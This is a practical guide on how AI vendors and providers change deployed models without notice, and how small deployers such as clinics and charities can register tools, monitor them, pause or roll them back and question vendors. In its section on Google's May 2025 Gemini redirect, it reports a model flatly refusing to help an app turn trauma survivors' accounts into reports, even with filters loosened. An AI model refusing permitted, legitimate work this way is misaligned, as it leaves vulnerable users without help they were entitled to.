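# Pausing, rolling back and resuming an AI tool after its vendor changes the model

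## What can change behind an AI tool, and what its users can see

Many organizations use AI tools for part of their work, and these tools run on another company's model. The companies behind a tool can change it while it is in use, sometimes without telling anyone. The organization then has to find out whether anything has changed and decide whether to keep using the tool, pause it, roll back to an earlier version or move the work elsewhere. Hospitals, charities, schools, councils and small firms often make that decision without machine-learning staff or access to the model.

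Doctors at a small clinic might use an AI assistant to draft letters to patients. After an appointment, a doctor enters a few notes, the assistant turns them into a letter in plain language, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Such tools are now common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 42% used AI to write messages for patient portals and 34% to write discharge summaries.

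### From provider to clinic

Two companies supply the clinic's assistant. The provider trains the large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to written requests, and lets others use it over the internet. The vendor sells the assistant. The vendor's software takes the doctor's notes, adds standing instructions about tone and length, and sends everything to the provider's model through an application programming interface, or API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The reply appears on the doctor's screen. The clinic is the deployer, which means it uses the tool in its own work and is responsible to patients for the letters.

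The chain is shorter when staff use ChatGPT directly, since OpenAI is both provider and vendor, and longer when the vendor reaches the model through a hosting company that did not train it, such as Amazon or Together AI. Few deployers build the whole tool themselves. Among hospitals with generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound), Richwine and colleagues found that 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the supplier of their electronic health records. Only 29% reported self-developed tools, and the researchers suspect that most of these are commercial models the hospital has adapted.

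The provider can retrain or replace the model, or change the filters around it. If it announces the change, the announcement goes to its customer, the vendor. The vendor can rewrite the standing instructions or move the assistant to a cheaper model, and whether the clinic hears about it depends on the contract and the vendor's habits. The clinic controls little more than its settings, its letter templates and what its doctors do with a draft. It may well be the last to learn of a change in letters that go out under its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, treats this as a basic accountability problem, because the deploying firm is responsible for the system but the provider controls the model inside it.

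### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects how a deployed AI system behaves, without public disclosure that links it to a named version and a date. A change announced only by a vague notice about "quality improvements" is therefore still silent. A change listed in a changelog with its version and date is not silent, though it can still surprise a clinic where nobody has opened the changelog.

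Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. The bottom layer is the model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its replies. A provider can train the weights further or replace them. It can also compress them by storing each number at lower precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. Two hosts may therefore serve the same model differently. Together AI publishes the low-precision format in which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but another host, Groq, does not disclose its format. In the clinic, new weights might lead the assistant to summarize a medication list that it used to copy out in full. That would be a regression, a task the tool did well before a change and does worse after it.

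Around the model sits the system, and much of what changes, changes here:

- The system prompt is the standing text that goes to the model with every request. On January 22, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised this text to make one ChatGPT model more conversational.
- Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Facchini cites Anthropic's redeployment of its Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026, with a new filter and the same weights. A filter that is nervous about overdoses could block a letter that the model would have written perfectly well.
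- Retrieval is the step that finds documents for the model to draw on. If the vendor rebuilds the search index, the assistant may start quoting last year's referral rules.
- Routing decides which of several models handles a request. In 2025 OpenAI was sending ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to different models from the rest.
- Reasoning effort is the amount of computing a model spends working through a problem before it answers.

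On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model in two of ChatGPT's settings. By mistake, it also shortened it in the Extended setting, which people choose for harder questions, and it restored that setting on February 4. The name on the screen stayed the same throughout, and the release notes mention the January cut only in the February entry, so for 25 days anyone relying on those notes had no way to know that the model was thinking for less time.

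The surface is the product through which people reach the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but not from the API, so a clinic whose doctors pasted notes into ChatGPT lost the model that day, while a clinic whose vendor called it through the API kept it. The following month OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations on newer ones, so a single conversation could contain responses from two models. Hosting also matters. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have.

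The question "has the model changed?" is therefore too narrow to put to a vendor, who can truthfully answer no even after changing the filter, the prompt and the thinking time.

### Aliases and pinned versions

Software calls a model by name. Some of these names are aliases, which the provider can point to newer models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives an example from July 2026, when the alias gpt-5.6 sent requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol. Google switched its alias gemini-flash-latest to one model in January 2026 and to another in May. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat has probably had the longest run of changes. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published these changes, but a vendor that wrote the name into its software in 2024 and never checked it again would have sold its customers a series of different tools.

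A pinned version, or snapshot, is a model name meant to always return the same fixed model. The name often includes a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but users can't reliably tell from a name's format whether it is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a pinned version. A name with a version number can also start returning a different model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has routed every request for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

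Even a true pin fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each pinned name but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change around them. It expects the visible differences to be minor, but Facchini offers some evidence that differences under a pinned name can be larger. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a startup, using identical prompts except for the founder's name, gender and university. The model favored founders from elite universities both times, but the gap fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly. The cause is unknown. The 2025 records do not include the version that answered, and with one repeat per model, Facchini could not measure how much results vary from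 run to run. Still, a pin seems to greatly reduce the risk of change without removing it.

The clinic's vendor chooses between an alias and a pinned version, and the clinic may not know there is a choice.

### What the clinic can and cannot observe

The clinic sees the letters the tool drafts. Doctors notice when drafts get longer, lose their warmth or need more correcting, and patients ring up about sentences they cannot follow. These signs are evidence of a change, but they are noisy. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains that the same request can produce different text each time by default, so the clinic can conclude very little from one strange letter.

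It can also read release notes, if it knows which company's notes to read. Abraham and Bucknall found that providers document launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behavior of existing models. A provider's notes also will not cover changes the vendor has made to its own instructions.

Some APIs return a version field, a short code, with each reply. OpenAI's is the system fingerprint. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration, and says infrastructure updates may change it a few times a year. It also changes when the vendor alters its own request settings. A new fingerprint is a useful warning, but it does not show what changed or whether the letters are worse as a result. The API returns the code to the vendor's software, so the clinic sees it only if the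 vendor passes it on.

An unchanged reported model name does not prove that nothing has changed. In Facchini's tests, Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 gave markedly different results five weeks apart while reporting the same name, although Facchini cannot say whether the difference was a lasting shift or noise.

The clinic cannot see the model's weights, their precision, the system prompt, the filters or the routing. Specialists outside the vendor can see little more. Abraham and Bucknall left system prompts and routing out of their measurements because outsiders cannot inspect them. They scored nine providers, and outsiders could not confirm for any of them that the model being served was the one in the published safety tests.

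### How many deployers test their tools

A deployer that cannot look inside a tool can still test it on its own cases. The best figures on how many do so come from US hospitals. They cover predictive AI, which produces risk scores, such as for readmission, whereas the clinic's assistant produces text. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had checked all or most of their predictive tools on local data in 2024.

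| Check on the hospital's own data | All hospitals using predictive AI | Members of multi-hospital systems | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 62% | 38% |

Between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the check, answered that they did not know. The survey had gone to the person at each hospital who knew most about its health IT.

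Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey to examine how often hospitals carried out the checks together. Nearly half of the hospitals using predictive models carried out all three on most or all of their models. About a third carried out none of the three on that many models, and 28% of that group already had generative AI in their health records.

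A clinic with a letter-writing tool is probably in a worse position than these numbers suggest. Hospitals reported the numbers themselves, and only about half replied. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but a letter has no single right answer, and Everson and colleagues describe the science of checking generative tools as still emerging. The question also did not separate testing before purchase from retesting after an update, and only retesting would catch a silent change. The figures also predate much of the growth in generative AI. Richwine and colleagues found that the share of hospitals using it more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 77%. Independent hospitals are the closest match to a small clinic, and most of them were not checking most of their tools for anything. A charity or a village school is unlikely to do better, though nobody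 seems to have counted.

### Why vendors change tools without notice

Most of the reasons for changing a model are respectable. Providers compete on capability and cost, as Facchini notes, so they always have some reason to retrain or retire a model. OpenAI shortened thinking times in January 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster replies. Google cited limited computing capacity as its reason for closing its Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026.

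The strongest case for letting a vendor change a model before explaining the change is a security fix. A company that has found a way around its own filter would be unwise to publish the gap and then wait thirty days to close it. Acting quickly also helps when an update goes wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A compulsory notice period would have delayed the withdrawal and kept the worse version in use.

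Many changes also do no harm. Facchini reran five models under the same names after five weeks, and three showed no change that remained significant after statistical correction. A clinic that received notices about every server adjustment would soon stop reading them.

But these arguments against advance notice don't rule out a dated note at the time of a change, like the one OpenAI published when it withdrew the o4-mini version. The provider also judges harmlessness across all its users. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to reduce unnecessary caveats, which most people would welcome, but in a letter to a patient the caveat may be the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

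### The choices open to the deployer

If the clinic's doctors suspect that their assistant has changed, they can keep using it and watch it more closely, which is reasonable if every draft still gets a careful reading. They can restrict it, perhaps keeping it for appointment letters but not for anything that mentions a dose. They can also pause it while someone looks into the problem. They don't need anyone's permission for any of this, but if they pause the tool they need a fallback, which is another way to get the work done while it is off. In a clinic, that may mean doctors typing letters in the evening.

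The clinic cannot roll the tool back on its own. It can return to an earlier version or configuration only if the vendor offers it and, where the model itself is at fault, only if the provider still serves the old model. Switching to another product doesn't depend on either, but nobody has tested the new tool on the clinic's letters, and its vendor can change it just as freely. If the clinic later resumes using the original assistant, the provider or the vendor may have changed it again in the meantime, so it may differ from both the version the doctors first trusted and the one they switched off.

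## Setting up change control for a tool the vendor can alter

A clinic can settle many of these questions before anything goes wrong. IT departments do this through change management, or change control, a routine meant to keep a change to one system from breaking the work that depends on it. Most of the routine is worth keeping for a tool that another company can alter, but some of it needs to be adapted.

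### How IT departments control change

Suppose the clinic's IT manager wants to install a new release of the appointment system. In a well-run department, the change goes through seven steps:

1. Request. The manager writes down what will change, why and when.
2. Impact assessment. The manager works out who uses the system, what other software connects to it and what a morning without bookings would cost.
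3. Approval. Someone else agrees or refuses. In a large organization this is often a committee, called a change advisory board.
4. Test. The manager installs the release on a copy of the system and tries the common tasks.
5. Staged release. One reception desk gets the new version first, and the others follow a few days later.
6. Back-out plan. Before the release, the manager writes down how to restore the old version and what would justify doing so.
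7. Review. A week or two later, the people involved ask whether the change worked and what it broke.

Few departments put every change through all seven. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance for running IT services, divides changes into three types. Standard changes are routine and low-risk, such as setting up a new laptop, and the organization approves them once as a class. It assesses and decides on each normal change separately. Emergency changes can't wait for that, perhaps because attackers are already using a security hole, so a smaller group approves them quickly and much of the paperwork follows later.

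US federal agencies use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of controls, NIST SP 800-53. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for those agencies, reproduces control CM-3 in *Configuration Management*. Under CM-3, an organization decides which types of change it will control, then reviews each proposed change and approves or rejects it. CM-4 also requires it to analyze the effects on security and privacy before making the change. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, a Texas adaptation of the control, requires each system's owner, or someone the owner names, to decide which changes must go through this process, and requires the process to provide for emergencies.

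### A change that nobody requested

The change control process starts with a request. When a provider shortens a model's thinking time or a vendor rewrites its standing instructions, nobody at the clinic files a request, so nobody there assesses the impact or approves the change. Any testing happened at another company, probably on cases very different from the clinic's letters. Every doctor may get the new behavior on the same morning. The back-out plan also fails, because the clinic has no old version to reinstall.

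Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, which reproduces NIST's discussion of the control, lists "unscheduled or unauthorized changes" among the changes an organization should control. An IT department usually finds such changes by comparing a system with its baseline configuration, a stored record of its approved settings. The clinic can't inspect the model to record its settings, so the closest it can get to a baseline is a collection of the assistant's past work.

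Filing a silent update as an emergency change would not help much, because the emergency route is for changes an organization wants to make quickly. Using it here would record the clinic as approving a change it never decided to make. If the vendor announces a change in advance, the announcement can serve as the request, and the clinic can follow the ordinary steps as long as the notice period leaves time for a test.

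### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Even customers who choose a cautious setting can receive changes they did not approve. An example from ordinary software is CrowdStrike's Falcon, which watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. New releases of the sensor, the program installed on each computer, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters. After that, customers could take the latest release or stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent the sensors Rapid Response Content, configuration data about attack behavior to look for, from its cloud. The customer's choice of sensor version did not apply to this content.

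At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out content containing an error that a bug in its checking program had let through. Windows computers crashed when they loaded the file. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The vendor's rollback stopped the damage from spreading, but airlines, banks and health services were still dealing with the disruption five days later, when the company published its review.

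The faulty file went to Windows computers that were online in those 78 minutes and running sensor version 7.11 or later. Version 7.11 had been generally available since February 28, so a customer two versions behind in July was almost certainly running that version or a later one. CrowdStrike does not say how many customers were in this position. It confirms that customers could choose the version only for sensor releases, and it promised to give them control over when and where content updates arrive.

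The sensor's own machine-learning models were in the part that customers could hold back. Pinning an AI model leaves a similar gap because the vendor can still change filters and prompts. A deployer should therefore ask the vendor which changes a pin or a "stable" setting holds back.

CrowdStrike also had reasons to trust the update. It had stress-tested that type of content in March, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked. A vendor's record of harmless updates is similarly weak evidence that the next one will be safe. An AI tool's failure can also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because an assistant that has stopped telling patients when to call back will still produce tidy letters.

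### Rules in regulated sectors

Banks have long had to manage models whose errors cost money. The main US guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, until three regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice as keeping an inventory of models, naming who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, and validating vendors' models even if the vendor withholds the code. Banks should also keep checking that a vendor's model is accurate and fit for its purpose. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the use or watch the results more closely. The same precautions are sensible for an AI tool that may have changed.

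The guidance does not cover the clinic's kind of tool, however. The regulators left generative AI out of its scope, along with agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), because both are new and changing quickly. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) assures banks that they will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

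The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners that creates no requirements. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence," following a presidential order. It suggests classifying a tool by what could happen if it fails and how much it does without a person. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists several suggestions that suit a tool someone else controls. After a material change, a bank may document again what the tool is for and what would lead the bank to suspend it. For tools with more serious consequences, it may also test its arrangements for suspension and recovery.

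The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to AI in medical devices in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without separate authorization for each, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. In ITIL's terms, the plan turns a normal change into a standard one. The plan is agreed between the regulator and the manufacturer, so the hospital using the device does not approve the changes, and a tool that only drafts letters may not count as a medical device at all. A deployer can still borrow the idea by asking its vendor, before signing a contract, which kinds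 of change the vendor will make without approval and how it tests them.

European medicines regulators have proposed a much stricter rule in draft Annex 22, an addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It would allow only static, deterministic models in critical parts of drug manufacturing. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Pinning a language model would not be enough, because a pinned model is static but can still give different outputs for the same input. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out generative AI and large language models for critical uses, but that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reassessing that position after the 2025 consultation and arranged a workshop on it for June 30 and July 1, 2026. The agency had received about 1,300 comments and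 in February expected a final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). In August, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as an unadopted draft.

England's National Health Service has a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, for hospitals, doctors' practices and care providers that deploy health IT. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. In its guidance, the NHS tells adopters to make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129 and to carry out their own clinical risk assessment. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 4* (2025), a consultancy's critique, notes that the maintenance clause applies the risk process to modifications and updates of the deployed system. A silent update is a modification, but an adopter can do little under the clause until someone knows the update has happened.

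The current version of DCB0160 dates from 2018. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address AI, and its focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, but NHS England expects future versions to draw on a newer legal duty to comply. In a study publicized by BMJ Group (2026) in August, researchers concluded that NHS organizations in England are already "systematically failing to comply" with the digital safety standards. A small charity should probably not try to write its own formal standard when hospitals with trained safety officers can't keep up with one.

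### Starting from a suspicion

The most useful idea in these rules for a small deployer is the banks' ongoing monitoring. A bank that sees a model performing worse than expected has reason to act, whether or not anyone has announced a change. A small deployer can build its whole procedure on this kind of monitoring. When staff notice something odd, they write it down, and that record replaces the change request used in ordinary change control.

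The record should describe what the person saw, such as "Three letters this morning left out the follow-up date", because that helps whoever investigates. "They've updated the model" is a guess that the deployer may never be able to confirm. People should be able to raise a concern without first proving that the model changed, because a new filter or a broken template can harm patients in the same way.

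The remaining steps then come in a different order. The deployer first decides whether to keep using the tool, restrict it or pause it while someone investigates. The impact assessment must also cover past work, since the tool may have been producing faulty output for days, some of it already sent out. The deployer then tests the tool and questions the vendor. Approval comes near the end, when the deployer decides whether to accept the changed tool, because the vendor's release of a change does not count as the deployer's approval.

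The obvious drawback is false alarms. These tools vary from one reply to the next, and people would soon abandon a process that stopped work for every clumsy sentence. Opening the process should therefore take only one line in a log, which somebody reads that day. Most entries will turn out not to matter, but five similar ones from different people in a week are hard to dismiss.

### The parts to have in place

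Before anyone suspects that a tool has changed, an organization needs a register of its AI tools, one person with authority to switch each tool off, a deputy for that person, a log, and a fallback that people have practiced.

The register can be a spreadsheet. The NIST catalog requires much the same for whole IT systems in control CM-8, which FedRAMP reproduces: an inventory that is accurate, includes every component and gets a regular review. For a charity that gives debt advice and uses an AI tool to draft replies to emails, one entry might look like this:

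| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and task | Inbox assistant; drafts replies to people asking for debt advice |
| Vendor and contact | The vendor's support address and account number |
| Provider, model and version | OpenAI, gpt-5.6; an alias, so the model behind it can change |
| Source and date of that information | Email from the vendor, November 12 |
| Worst likely error | Wrong deadline for answering a court claim |
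| Can switch it off | Operations manager; deputy, head of advice |
| How to switch it off | Settings page, "Drafting", off for all users |
| Fallback | Advisers write replies from templates |

"Vendor will not say" is an acceptable entry in the register for the model, and a useful one when the contract comes up for renewal. The register should also include AI features in software the organization bought for other reasons, such as meeting summaries in a video-calling program. These are easy to forget because nobody decided to buy an AI tool.

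The person named to switch the tool off needs an administrator's login and must know which setting stops the tool and whether using it also deletes stored work. They should not need a director's permission. Bank regulators warn about conflicts of interest in such roles. Small organizations have them too, because the colleague who championed a tool may be slow to admit that it has got worse. With 40 staff there may be no one else to choose, in which case a skeptic makes a good deputy.

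The deputy matters most outside office hours. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, arrived shortly after five in the morning in London and just after midnight in New York. Deputies need their own logins, because a borrowed password often fails when the system sends a confirmation code to the absent manager's phone.

The log holds the date, the tool, what the person saw, a copy of the output and the request that produced it, and later the decision and the reason for it. It should also hold examples of the tool's ordinary good work from before any trouble, so that staff don't have to rely on memory to establish what it used to do. Staff should remove clients' personal details before adding material to the log.

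An organization can't know whether its fallback works until people have tried it. Suppose the charity answers 60 emails a day. Checking and correcting the tool's drafts at four minutes each takes four hours, while writing replies from a template at twelve minutes each takes twelve hours. Each day the tool is off, the charity needs about one more full-time person or a rule about which emails can wait. Half a day's rehearsal would replace these invented figures with real ones. It would also show whether newer advisers, who may never have written a reply without the tool, can do it.

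### A one-page procedure for a 40-person charity

The debt-advice charity could run the following with the staff it has.

1. The operations manager keeps the register. Every three months, the manager asks each vendor which model and version its tool uses and what else has changed, and records the answer.
2. The operations manager can switch off any AI tool without asking anyone. The head of advice can do so whenever the manager is away, including evenings and weekends. Both test their logins twice a year.
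3. Twice a year, advisers work for half a day without each tool that handles clients' cases and note what went wrong.
4. Anyone who sees a strange or worrying result stops using the tool for that case and adds it to the log. If a client could come to harm, they also phone the manager or the deputy at once.
5. The manager reads new entries the same working day, looks for similar ones and decides whether to continue, restrict the tool or switch it off. The decision and the reason go in the log.
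6. The manager tells staff in one short message what they may and may not use. The manager then asks the vendor whether the model, instructions, filters, document search or settings have changed, and on what date.
7. An adviser checks replies sent since the last day the tool was known to work well, starting with those that mention courts, evictions or deadlines. The charity corrects any mistakes with the client directly.
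8. The tool returns to full use only after the manager has tried it on saved cases and signed the log. Two advisers use it for a week before everyone else does.
9. A month later, the manager and the head of advice reread the entries and correct this page.

The page relies on people noticing problems, so a decline that is slight each month, or that affects only clients who write in Polish, could go unlogged for a long time. The page also has no threshold for switching a tool off and no method for telling a real change from ordinary variation.

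The page also doesn't provide the independence that bank regulators look for, because one manager keeps the register, judges the problem and approves the tool's return to use. A charity that provides care for the NHS would also need a clinical risk assessment and a clinical safety officer. The page doesn't cover staff who paste a client's email into a chatbot on their own phone, where the manager has nothing to switch off. When the operations manager and the head of advice are both on vacation, nobody has the authority to act, so a charity of this size may want to authorize a third person.

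## Finding out what vendors promise about versions and notice

The charity's operations manager asks each vendor every three months what has changed. Specific questions will get more useful replies than this general one. It is best to send them in writing before signing a contract, when the vendor has the most reason to answer, and to copy the answers into the register.

### Six questions for the vendor

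For the charity's inbox assistant, good and bad answers might look like this:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the tool use, and whose service runs it? | gpt-5.6, through OpenAI's own API | A leading large language model |
| Is that name an alias or a pinned version? | An alias, which currently leads to gpt-5.6-sol | The tool always uses the latest model |
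| Who can change the model, instructions, filters and document search? | OpenAI can change the model and its own filters; the vendor's product manager approves all other changes | Nothing changes without thorough testing |
| How much notice will the charity get? | 14 days for the vendor's own changes; the vendor forwards OpenAI's notices within two working days | Customers hear about important changes |
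| Where does the vendor publish changes? | On a dated changelog page, with an email to the operations manager | On its blog |
| Does the tool save the version with each answer? | Yes, and the charity can download the record | The engineers could probably find out |

A good answer is specific enough for the charity to check. If the vendor names gpt-5.6, the manager can look it up in OpenAI's changelog, which isn't possible with "a leading large language model". An answer can also be good when the news is bad. A vendor that admits to using an alias has at least checked, and the charity then knows to test the tool more often. The first time the charity asks, "We don't know, but we'll ask OpenAI" is also acceptable.

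The charity should ask whose service runs the model because services can retire the same model on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until September 10. Two vendors could therefore have correctly said they used Claude 3 Haiku but faced retirement dates 143 days apart.

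The version record takes the vendor little effort to keep and is most useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if an adviser finds a reply with the wrong court deadline and the record shows that the model changed on November 12, the charity can start by checking replies sent since that day. If the version hasn't changed, the tool may still be at fault.

### The Gemini redirect of May 2025

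In the spring of 2025, some developers whose software used Google's gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 took the date in the name to mean that the version was pinned and would not change. On May 6, Google released a newer preview, 05-06, and began sending requests for the March version to it.

Google announced this the same day in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), a developer blog post mainly about the new model's coding skills. Kilpatrick mentioned in one sentence near the end that the March name now pointed to the May version, "so no action is required". Willison (2025), who maintains software for calling Gemini models, rushed out an update to support the new name before reading that sentence.

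Under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, the redirect was not a silent update, because Google named both versions and gave a date. But the post did not mention any change in what the model would refuse to discuss, and such a change broke an app for survivors of sexual violence. Survivors wrote down what had happened to them, and the app turned their accounts into structured reports for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* identifies the developer as Jack Darcy, of Brisbane, whose apps, by Darcy's account, were used by therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies.

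Gemini's API lets developers loosen its safety filters, and the app let users turn off its own filtering so they could describe an assault in their own words. After the update, the model refused anyway. The developer's post on Google's forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes flat refusals and "hollow boilerplate". Techzine also reports Darcy's account that people got stuck midway through intake interviews and that a second developer's app, for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, failed in the same way. Google confirmed it knew of the report but gave no explanation at the time, so it is unclear whether the new model's training or a filter around it caused the refusals.

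Some developers learned of the switch from the version field that Gemini's API returns with each response. One paying customer wrote in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that they had been getting unusable, cut-off text for a week. They had already spent hours looking for the fault in their own code. Their software requested the March version, but the field showed the May one. A vendor that recorded this field and set an alert for changes could have found out about the switch on the first day.

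The March model was still available in some places. In the thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported that a free experimental version still identified itself as 03-25. Google then paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. A developer in the *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thread next tried Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. The developer set the model's randomness as low as possible, sent the same requests to the March and May versions, and got clearly different outputs. The March name therefore seems to have led to the March model on Vertex AI and to the May model on another Google service. The test was informal and the developer anonymous, but it gave others a way to return to the version they wanted.

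Some developers found that the new model followed instructions better, while many of another team's internal tests were now failing. Both may well have been right about their own work.

Google formally replied eight days later, according to the thread's updated title. It thanked developers and said it would take their feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" into account, but did not promise to restore the March version or to stop redirecting dated names.

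In Google's defense, the model's name included the word "preview", and providers make weaker promises about previews, which they offer mainly for trying out new models. One critic on the forum conceded that the preview policy technically allowed the redirect, and another user pointed out that such models were not intended for live services. Redirecting requests also kept most apps running, whereas switching off the March version would have broken all of them at once, although the errors would have alerted every developer to the change.

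The May version did not last long either. According to a user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), Google sent an email saying it would retire that version on June 19, about six weeks after its release. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* says Google later redirected that name as well. A deployer should therefore ask whether its tool runs on a model labeled "preview", "experimental" or "beta". If it does, the vendor should have a good reason for using it and a tested replacement.

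### What providers publish about versions

A vendor often knows only what the provider publishes. The most detailed measure of this is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall released in August 2026. They used public documents and ordinary API access to score nine providers on 29 questions, including whether customers can pin a version, whether the changelog covers changes in behavior and how much notice the provider gives before retiring a model. They also scored seven hosting companies on four separate questions.

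The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. For a deployer, the individual findings are more useful than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the version behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
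| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The dated version behind the provider's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to verify that the model being served is the one in the safety tests | 0 of 9 |

Only five of the nine document a version that customers can pin, so a vendor that claims to have pinned a model should be able to show the provider's documentation for the pinned version.

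Fewer providers use their changelogs to describe changes in how an existing model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall put the number at four of nine in their text but three of nine in the label beside it, and it isn't clear from their appendix which is right. Either way, most providers could change a model's behavior without their changelogs showing it.

Staff who use a chatbot directly get even less information. Of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A school whose teachers use a chatbot through the provider's website probably can't fill in the version field in its register.

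Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and the seventh, Fireworks AI, met two. Replicate had the strongest form of pinning. It identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available. A customer who saves the code can later confirm that the version hasn't changed. Because Replicate already offers this, other providers can't easily argue that it is impossible.

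The Scorecard also covers permission to test. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking (the systematic testing of a model) or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which scored second highest overall, is one of them. These clauses seem aimed mainly at competitors, and a provider is unlikely to pursue a charity for checking its own email drafts. Still, the charity should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that testing the tool and discussing the results with others is allowed.

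One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. Parts of Meta's API were behind a waiting list during the study, which limited what the researchers could verify. The scores cover only public information, so a provider with a low score may still notify its large customers privately. A high score also doesn't mean that a provider rarely changes its models. Small differences in rank mean little. For example, OpenAI has one more point than Cohere but a slightly lower percentage, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

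A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment of how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One indicator is whether the company discloses how it names and retires versions, another is whether it publishes a changelog, and a third, on quantization, is whether it discloses the numerical precision of the model it serves to customers. Most of the others concern matters such as training data, energy use and risk testing.

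The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. The team made several indicators stricter, which may account for some of the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

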